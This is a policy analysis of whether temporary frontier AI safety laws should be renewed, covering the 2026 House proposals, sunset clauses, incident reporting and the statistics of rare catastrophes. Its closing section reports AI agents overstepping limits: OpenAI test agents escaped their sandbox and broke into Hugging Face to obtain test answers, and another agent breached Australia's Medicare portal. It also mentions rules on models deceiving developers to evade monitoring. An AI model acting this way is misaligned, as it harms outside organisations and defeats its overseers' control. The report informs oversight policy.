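# What evidence should decide whether temporary frontier AI safety rules are renewed

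## Frontier AI rules with an expiry date

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A typical rule requires a company to publish its plan for avoiding a catastrophe and report serious incidents to the government. Some proposals add outside audits. California and the European Union have such rules in force. The United States has no federal statute, though two House members proposed two versions of one in the summer of 2026. The earlier version would lapse after three years unless Congress voted to keep it.

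Lawmakers voting on renewal would need a record of what the rules had done. How much that record must prove depends on legal details, mainly what happens if the legislature does nothing.

### What happens if nobody votes

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. That vote is called reauthorization, or renewal, and the legislature can change the law in the same vote. Congress often renews laws this way. For example, one of the 2026 House proposals would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

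A review clause is weaker than an expiry date because it only requires someone to study the law by a certain date. The law stays in force whatever the study finds. Some legislatures combine the two in a sunset review, a formal study that must take place before the law expires.

A permanent rule stays in force until Congress repeals it, while a temporary one expires unless Congress renews it. Either step requires a bill to pass the House, then the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes, and then get past the president. The bill can stall at any of these points. If the evidence on a safety rule is mixed after three years and Congress is evenly split, the rule will therefore survive if it is permanent and lapse if it is temporary.

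A wary legislator may agree to a frontier AI rule that expires after three years but not to an indefinite one. The deadline also forces legislators to review thresholds and definitions that may be out of date. But a useful rule can lapse because the legislature had no time to renew it, and companies may put less into a compliance program that the law might not require three years later.

### The June draft

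Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) highlighted the draft's limit on state law in its headline and also reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft covers subjects as varied as teacher training and liquid cooling for computers, and its first title contains the frontier rules.

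The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. If they had more than $500 million, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the demanding duties apply only to these larger companies. The rules address catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

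Section 111, on transparency, requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets the risk thresholds it tests its models against, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft. A company that changes its framework significantly has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment carried out under a framework.

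The same section requires a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident to report it within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The term "critical safety incident" covers unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations of the section carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

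Section 112 adds the audits. Starting a year after enactment, and every six months after that, a large frontier developer must retain an independent verification organization, an outside body that the Center licenses. The auditor checks whether the company is complying with the law and with its own framework, and judges whether the framework is good enough. The draft defines "good enough" as mitigating risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than compliance, and the draft leaves the methods largely to the auditors, subject to the Center's approval. The reports go to the Center and are exempt from public-records requests.

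Section 121, the preemption clause, would stop any state from enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still apply generally applicable laws and regulate what happens once a model is deployed.

Each of Sections 111, 112 and 121 expires three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it prior to that date." If Congress did nothing, developers' federal duties and their protection from state rules on model development would end on the same day. A company that disliked the audits would therefore have to weigh them against the prospect of many different state laws.

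Each section has its own sunset, and nothing in the three clauses requires Congress to renew the sections together. A later Congress could extend section 121 alone, which would keep states out of a field where the federal government no longer required anything. It could also keep the federal duties and let preemption lapse. Renewal therefore involves several decisions, and evidence for one may not settle another. For example, evidence that the audits work supports renewing section 112 but does little to show whether states should stay out.

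The title's section establishing the Center also terminates after three years, but it does not mention reauthorization. The Commerce Department's power to write regulations under section 111 expires at the same time. If Congress renewed the duties but overlooked these two provisions, companies would be sending reports to an office with no statutory basis. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the Center for fiscal years 2027 through 2029.

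The whistleblower protection in section 113 has no expiry date. An employee or contractor who suffers retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and could sue if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide the complaint. But the protection would shrink if the other sections lapsed, because it covers reports of violations of federal law related to AI. Once no federal law required a safety framework, an employee who revealed that a company was ignoring its framework would have trouble pointing to a violation, unless the conduct broke some other federal law.

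The draft also requires reports that could inform a renewal vote, though none is intended for that purpose. Starting January 1, 2028, the Center's director must send Congress a yearly summary of incidents, with company names removed, and yearly recommendations on the definitions, gaps in the director's legal authority and possible legislation. None of the three sunset clauses requires a study of whether the law should continue. The main duties would begin a year after enactment, leaving about two years of experience before the deadline.

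### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced a narrower, stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, keeps the published frameworks, incident reports and outside reviews, with some changes. Developers would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Reportable incidents now include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk now has to involve a single incident.

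The outside reviews that the bill requires depend on a developer's size. Large developers, defined by revenue and by at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must be assessed at least every six months on whether their frameworks are adequate.

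The three-year sunsets are gone, so neither the federal duties nor the preemption in section 9 has an end date. The preemption is narrower than in the June version. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States keep their power over protecting minors, their own purchases of AI systems and most uses of AI by others.

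Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed parts of the bill but objected to its open-ended preemption of state AI laws. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside auditors would take years to build. He argued that without a sunset, the bill would end up "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws." ARI also criticized the bill for dropping the whistleblower channel that was in the June draft.

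The bill's text supports the complaint about timing. The adequacy assessments become mandatory only a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first auditor with capacity to do the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing. Section 9 has no such delay. "Permanently" is a little strong, since Congress can amend any statute. But a state that wanted its authority back would need a majority in both chambers and probably the president's signature, whereas under the June draft it would have needed only for Congress to fail to agree.

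The bill has periodic reviews instead of a sunset, and none of them decides whether the law stays in force. The Commerce Department must review its regulations on safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years, and it must publish its reasons on the thresholds. It may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so its review can release companies from the law but cannot bring new ones in. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report annually on whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent of the industry.

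The bill does set expiry dates for one kind of order. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on, or use of, a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order may follow, and it lapses after 90 days unless renewed. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal." Congress gets a copy within three days, and the developer can challenge the renewal in court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes this as the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

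This standard for renewal is stricter than anything in the June draft. The Secretary must state current facts and defend them, whereas Congress, deciding whether to keep a whole law, could renew it without making any finding or let it lapse without giving a reason.

The Secretary must rescind an order early if the restricted activity would pose no imminent catastrophic risk without it. Three months without an incident under a suspension therefore don't show that the order can be lifted, because the suspension may have prevented one. The same problem applies to a three-year safety law, on a much larger scale and with far more possible causes to separate.

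### Where the proposals stand

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The June text was a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. That month, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

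The bill is unlikely to return in the same form. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January dies, and the next House will have a Democratic majority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a rewrite that would protect stronger state rules is already under way. Trahan published a new summary on November 19 calling for "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Part of the industry still wants a single national rulebook, as Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version will again include an end date.

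If the June draft's provisions expired, every state would regain the power to regulate model development. A federal floor would let states keep stronger laws, so little would change in those states when it expired. It would mainly be people in states with weaker rules or none who lost protection, and companies would have less reason to want the federal law renewed than under the June draft.

### Other frontier AI laws

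No frontier AI safety rule with an expiry date is known to be in force anywhere, so no legislature has yet had to decide whether to renew one. Evidence about how such votes go has to come from other fields. The June draft is most similar to another unenacted proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced models and end that program after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

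| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Does it expire? | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes: main frontier duties and preemption after 3 years | Yearly reports to Congress, none specifically on renewal |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | No, apart from emergency orders | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every 2 years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in the Senate | Yes: testing program after 7 years | Plan for permanent oversight, with updates to Congress |
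| California SB 53 | In force | No | Yearly recommendations on definitions |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | No | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phasing in | No | Full evaluation by August 2029, then every 4 years |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and resembles the June draft in several ways, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. It remains in force until the legislature repeals it. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. These recommendations address who the law covers, a narrower question than whether the law is worth having. New York's RAISE Act also has no end date. It sets a 72-hour reporting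 deadline and requires a new office in the state's financial regulator to publish annual reports.

Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier safety bill shortly before the June draft came out, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of state and federal proposals. It is too early to cite that bill as an example of either a sunset or a permanent rule.

The EU AI Act has the most elaborate review schedule of the group. The European Commission must evaluate the whole regulation by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. It can propose amendments, but the law continues regardless. The Act also has a third kind of default, which applies to the Commission's power to adjust certain technical provisions, including the thresholds for the most capable models. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time and must report on it nine months before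 each period ends. The power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects.

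## What a renewal decision has to establish

A legislature has good reason to renew a frontier AI safety rule if the risk that prompted the rule still exists, the rule reduces that risk, the reduction justifies the burden the rule imposes, and renewal would leave the country better off than the laws that would apply if the rule lapsed.

Each of these findings needs its own evidence. Tests of what new models can do help show whether the risk exists, but they don't show whether requiring companies to publish safety frameworks reduces it. For example, legislators could be certain that a model can help someone build a biological weapon without knowing whether the rule makes an attack less likely. A company's compliance budget is mainly evidence of what the rule costs.

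All four findings are about the next few years but have to rely on evidence from the last few. An audit requirement might work well for the models of 2028 and poorly for those of 2031. A company that has already built a reporting system won't have to build it again, so its compliance costs may be lower in the next three years than in the first three.

### What would replace the rules

It makes sense to work out first which rules would apply if the federal ones expired, because that is the baseline for judging both risk and cost. If the main parts of the June draft expired, California and New York could again enforce their incident-reporting laws, so large developers would still have reporting duties unless those states had since repealed the laws. If no state required audits as demanding as those in section 112, the audits would be the main loss. Comparing the federal rules with no rules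 at all would therefore exaggerate what the federal rules achieve.

It could also exaggerate their cost. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the federal rules costs the industry $100 million a year, and complying with the state laws that would return costs $80 million. Renewal then costs only $20 million a year more than letting the law lapse. If there were many conflicting state laws and complying with them cost $150 million, renewal would save the industry $50 million a year, even if it did nothing for safety.

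Federal rules can also be weaker than the state laws they displace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with tobacco. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs warning that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Weaker federal regulation later preempted more assertive state efforts. If the federal AI rules were similarly weak, people in some states might be safer after the rules lapsed.

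### Expiry as a way to learn

The best-known case for temporary laws is that they let legislators decide twice. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that a legislature acting on a poorly understood problem will often get it wrong. By the time the law expires, legislators know at least as much as they did at the start, and usually more, so their second decision is more likely to be right. This benefit is largest when uncertainty is high. If the first decision was probably correct, a second vote mostly adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

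Gersen also expects expiry dates to limit the damage from public alarm. People tend to overestimate risks that are new, vivid or catastrophic, and politicians often give in to pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act while alarm is high without committing to the law for the long term. Gersen doesn't assume that waiting would be safer, since people may have underestimated the risk before it became news.

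Finally, Gersen argues that companies usually know more about their business than legislators do, and that a company that has to come back for another vote has a reason not to mislead Congress the first time. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop funding a company between stages. Gersen concludes that temporary law should be the default for newly recognized risks.

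The evidence for this theory, including Gersen's own, is mixed. In a case study of federal terrorism insurance after September 11, the prospect of a second vote did not make the industry candid. Insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, although they had sought similar federal help with natural disasters for years. Gersen also concedes that legislators may ignore better information. Kysar (2011) denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

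Another objection is that expiry dates create uncertainty. A deadline makes companies hesitate to invest in compliance and leaves states unsure whether to keep staff for laws they can't currently enforce. Legal scholars disagree about how serious this uncertainty is, and Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, asks whether such clauses are a blessing or a curse for legal certainty.

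This uncertainty can also distort the evidence. Gersen acknowledges that companies may treat a temporary law differently from a permanent one, which would undermine it as an experiment. Developers that expect the rules to lapse might do the minimum, making a permanent rule look less effective than it would be, while those that want to impress Congress before the vote might be unusually careful, making it look more effective. Without some way to tell which happened, three years of conduct under the June draft would be weak evidence of what to expect over the following ten.

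An expiry date does not produce evidence by itself. *Experimental Rules* (2014) uses "experimental rules" to mean rules that expire automatically and are meant to generate data before they do, and it finds that agencies rarely adopt them. The June draft only partly fits this description because it would collect reports without specifying what Congress should compare them with.

### The quiet record and the Voting Rights Act

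If three years pass without an AI catastrophe, opponents of renewal will argue that the rules were never needed, and supporters will argue that the rules worked. Congress and the Supreme Court have already had this argument over a different law.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting laws. Section 5 contained this requirement, called preclearance, and a formula in section 4(b) determined which places it covered. Congress set the requirement to expire after five years but kept renewing it, most recently in 2006 for another 25 years.

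In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from 6.7 percent in 1965 to 76.1 percent in 2004, when it was slightly above the rate for white residents. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed voting changes in the first decade of preclearance, but only 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

Congress compiled thousands of pages of evidence before that vote. The federal appeals court that later reviewed the renewal considered six kinds: the Attorney General's objections, requests for more information about proposed changes, successful discrimination lawsuits, the use of federal election observers, lawsuits over preclearance, and the deterrent effect of section 5. The court found adequate evidence for keeping preclearance. It thought the evidence for singling out these places was weaker, but still upheld the formula.

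In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) struck down, by five votes to four, the Voting Rights Act's formula for deciding which places needed federal preclearance to change their voting rules. The majority held that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs." The law's defenders had argued that the covered places were behaving well partly because preclearance deterred them from discriminating. The majority answered that this argument would make section 5, the preclearance requirement, "effectively immune from scrutiny," since anyone could credit deterrence for a clean record. It also faulted Congress for reenacting a formula based on voting tests and turnout from the 1960s and early 1970s despite all the evidence it had gathered.

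Justice Ginsburg replied in *Ruth Bader Ginsburg Dissent in Shelby Co. v. Holder* that ending preclearance while it was still working was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm" because you aren't getting wet. She and the three justices who joined her thought Congress was entitled to keep the law to complete the gains and prevent backsliding.

Both sides had a point. If reviewers could always credit a clean record to deterrence, no safety rule would ever fail a review. But the majority's reasoning can penalize a law for succeeding. A review can avoid both problems by looking for evidence of danger that doesn't depend on whether harm occurred under the rule. In the voting case, this included lawsuits under a separate, nationwide ban on discrimination. Because preclearance covered only some states, judges could also compare those states with the rest. Judge Williams, who dissented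 in the appeals court, found that the five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones.

A national AI law would make such a comparison difficult because it would cover every large American developer and, through preemption, stop states from trying different rules. Congress could compare developers just above and below the revenue threshold, but the biggest companies have no obvious counterparts that the law would leave out.

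The ruling probably wouldn't threaten a renewed AI law, because the majority was worried about a federal law that treated states unequally, and the AI proposals regulate companies. The majority's criticism of the coverage formula is still useful, though. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations is also a coverage formula, and it might cover the wrong companies a few years later. Evidence that the duties work would not show that they still apply to the right developers.

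### What a few quiet years can show

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use the space shuttle Challenger to warn against trusting a clean record. Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and they argue that this success contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were also weak statistical evidence of safety. If each flight had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 5 percent of the time, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the record can't rule out a failure rate of more than one in four.

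The same reasoning applies to years without an AI catastrophe. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT). Over three years, this chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 1, so three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about one a year. If the true rate were one every ten years, there would be about a three in four chance of seeing no catastrophe in three years.

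A vote on renewal depends on comparing two explanations for a period without a catastrophe, that the rule worked or that it made no difference. Suppose the risk without the rule is 0.1 catastrophes a year and the rule either halves it or does nothing. Over the two years of experience that the June draft would allow, the chance of no catastrophe is 90 percent if the rule works and 82 percent if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is e^0.1, or about 1.1, which measures how strongly two years without a catastrophe would favor the explanation that the rule works. A legislator who began with even odds would end up about 52 or 53 percent confident that it does.

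It would take about 60 years without an incident to favor "the rules work" by a factor of 20, which most people would consider strong evidence. If the risk were smaller, it would take even longer.

| Catastrophes per year without the rule | With a rule that halves them | Chance of two quiet years, without and with the rule | Quiet years needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 82% and 90% | About 60 |
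| 0.01 | 0.005 | 98% and 99% | About 600 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 99.8% and 99.9% | About 6,000 |

A quiet record gives almost no support to opponents of renewal either. Two quiet years are, again, only 1.1 times as likely if there was never any risk as they are if the risk was 0.1 a year and the rule halved it.

If exactly one catastrophe happened in those two years, it would favor "the rule does nothing" over "the rule halves the risk" by a factor of about 1.8. That would count against the rule but wouldn't settle the question, because a catastrophe will sometimes happen even under a rule that halves the risk. The catastrophe would also be strong evidence that the risk exists, which is a reason to want some rule.

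Common events are far more informative. Suppose there would be ten serious but noncatastrophic incidents a year without the rule and five with it. A count of ten incidents over two years would then be about 21 times as likely if the rule worked as if it had no effect. Two years of such data would be as informative as 60 years without a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that Congress knows the earlier rate and that companies report incidents as fully as before. It also assumes that whatever reduces these incidents also reduces catastrophes, which may not be true.

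In all of these examples, the underlying risk is constant. But AI models are becoming more capable, so the risk could rise from year to year. Quiet years with older models would then be even weaker evidence about the period a renewal would cover.

### When a small reduction is worth paying for

A rule can be worth keeping even if its effect is too small to detect. To break even, it must lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe by an amount equal to its yearly cost divided by the loss from one catastrophe.

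Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cause $100 billion in harm. To break even, the rule has to lower the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. If the probability is 1 percent without the rule, the rule has to bring it down to 0.9 percent. If the probability is only 0.05 percent without the rule, the rule isn't worth its cost on these figures even if it eliminates the risk.

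How much a rule must reduce risk to justify its cost depends heavily on the size of the loss. A rule that costs $100 million a year would have to lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe at the June draft's $1 billion threshold by at least ten percentage points. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

Counting disasters could not come close to verifying that a rule meets these thresholds. If a rule reduced the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favor "the rule works" over "the rule does nothing" by a factor of 20. A legislator who insists on this kind of proof before renewing any rule would therefore reject some rules that are easily worth their cost. But a large potential loss is not enough to justify a rule, because the rule must also reduce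 the probability of that loss. A framework that a company publishes and ignores would fail that test.

The formula requires putting a dollar value on lives, and it omits any value that reports may have as information for regulators and researchers. Costs should include useful products that a rule delays as well as the salaries of compliance staff, and should exclude what companies would have spent anyway. Still, the formula makes a vague disagreement specific. On the illustrative figures, someone who votes against renewal because of cost is judging that the rule lowers the yearly risk by less than one in a thousand, and can explain why.

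### Who should have to prove what

Because of the sunset clause, supporters must win another vote to keep the rules in force. How good their evidence should be is a separate question. AI policy scholars have debated it since California's fight over SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy." They warned that major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. They also recommended considering marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. A rule on a model can't prevent much harm if a would-be attacker could get the same help from a library.

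On this view, supporters of renewal bear the burden of proof, and the more a rule commits the country to, the more they have to prove. The 2024 statement doesn't define "highly committal," but it favors more transparency and suggests that a registry of capable models might help, so its standard for a three-year reporting duty is presumably lower than its standard for a power to shut a model down. It also proposes a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree beforehand on what to do if it does.

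Casper and his coauthors wrote their paper partly as a reply. They agree that evidence is indispensable but think that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented ones. Industry funds or employs many of the researchers, and Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company ties that weren't disclosed in it. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

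Casper and his coauthors base their main argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including incident reporting, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

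In a renewal vote, this reasoning would require opponents of the reporting duties to show that the duties cost too much or reveal too little. Supporters would still have to justify restrictions on what companies can build or release, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

The argument is more convincing when a legislature first adopts a process rule than when it renews one. Congress can reasonably require reports because it knows too little, but three years later it can check whether anyone learned anything from them. If the reports turned out to be boilerplate, continued ignorance would be a reason to rewrite the requirement rather than renew it unchanged. Casper and his coauthors also call the downside of registering models "practically negligible," which is plausible for registration but harder to believe of an audit every six months. An audit also goes beyond paperwork when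 the auditor judges whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, takes a position between these two. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both the report and the 2024 statement. In the report, he and his colleagues still focus on marginal risk but explicitly reject the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They would also count simulations, adversarial tests of models and comparisons with other industries. In the oil industry, for example, ExxonMobil researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago while the company publicly emphasized uncertainty.

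Under this broader view of evidence, a lack of recorded incidents would not decide the renewal vote by itself. The view's weakness is that early warnings proved right in all three of the report's main historical cases (tobacco, fossil fuels and internet security). Legislators who rely on such comparisons should also look at warnings that proved wrong, or they will nearly always conclude that they should regulate.

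The California report doesn't argue for or against any particular law or assign a burden of proof. Its "trust but verify" approach would make developers supply information about their models and let outsiders check it. Legislators would then weigh the results without a presumption either way. This approach is sensible for facts that only the companies have, such as what they spend on compliance or how often their safeguards fail. If a developer withholds its incident data, Congress shouldn't treat the gap as evidence that there were no incidents.

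None of these three works says who should have to justify renewing preemption. The argument for process rules seems to imply that preemption's supporters should, because preemption reduces what Congress can learn. If California required audits and Texas did not, researchers could at least look for differences in how developers behaved, although a company that operates nationwide might follow the stricter law everywhere.

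## Incident records

Incidents short of a catastrophe happen often enough for Congress to learn from them within two or three years, if the record is reasonably complete. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about two dozen cases in which their AI models took unauthorized actions, including break-ins at outside organizations. Nearly everything the public knows about these cases comes from the companies or the victims. California's reporting law was in force throughout, but state officials said it did not cover the best-known case.

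### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue dating from 2020, held roughly 1,600 incidents by mid-2026. Anyone can submit a news story about harm or near harm involving AI, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group stories about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a similar monitor that uses software to scan the world's news. The monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm was plausible.

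Both collections depend on what journalists cover. They record harms with a visible victim, such as a deepfake scam, and tend to miss what happens inside a company's test systems. They also cover every kind of AI, so their totals are of little use for judging the few companies that a frontier rule would regulate. They are more useful as a check on those companies, because journalists can report an incident without the developer's cooperation.

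Developers' disclosures contain more detail because only the developer has the full logs, but the developer also chooses what to publish. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and warned that other developers might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed one soon afterward.

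A company that discloses a lot can look more dangerous than one that discloses nothing. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect candid companies to face more scrutiny than uncooperative ones as long as reporting is mostly voluntary. That gives every company a reason to disclose less.

Mandatory incident reports to government are meant to take the choice of whether to report away from the company. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to open a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public. Officials would have to review every developer's report, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive copies. Large developers would also send a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

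Congress would see much less. As under the June draft, it would get only a yearly anonymized summary, and this one would combine the incidents and leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets or security. With only a few large developers, a national total could hide that one company accounted for most of the incidents.

### What California has received

California's SB 53 has a similar channel. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit incident reports confidentially. The page doesn't show how many reports the office has received.

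Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked about this at a hearing on August 10. According to a CalMatters transcript, Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, did not give a number. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state knew about the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures. Bauer-Kahan thought these disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted Bauer-Kahan as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

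The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due around January 2027. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* had no entries for 2026 as of August. A total of zero in the summary could mean that no incident met the law's definition or that companies failed to report some that did, so it would not show that there were few incidents in 2026.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois use an identical definition.

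KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models escaped. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. They think it would be harder to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

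This definition may not last. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state released its next steps in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

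If California broadens the definition of an incident in 2027, the number of reports will probably jump even if models behave as they did before. The state could avoid confusion by counting incidents under both definitions for a year or two.

### Sorting the incidents of 2026

Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill's definition covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception. None of the main incidents of 2026 is known to have involved stolen weights or caused close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whether they would count therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill doesn't define.

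The best-known incident came to light in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) said the models had broken away from human control.

In June, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June.

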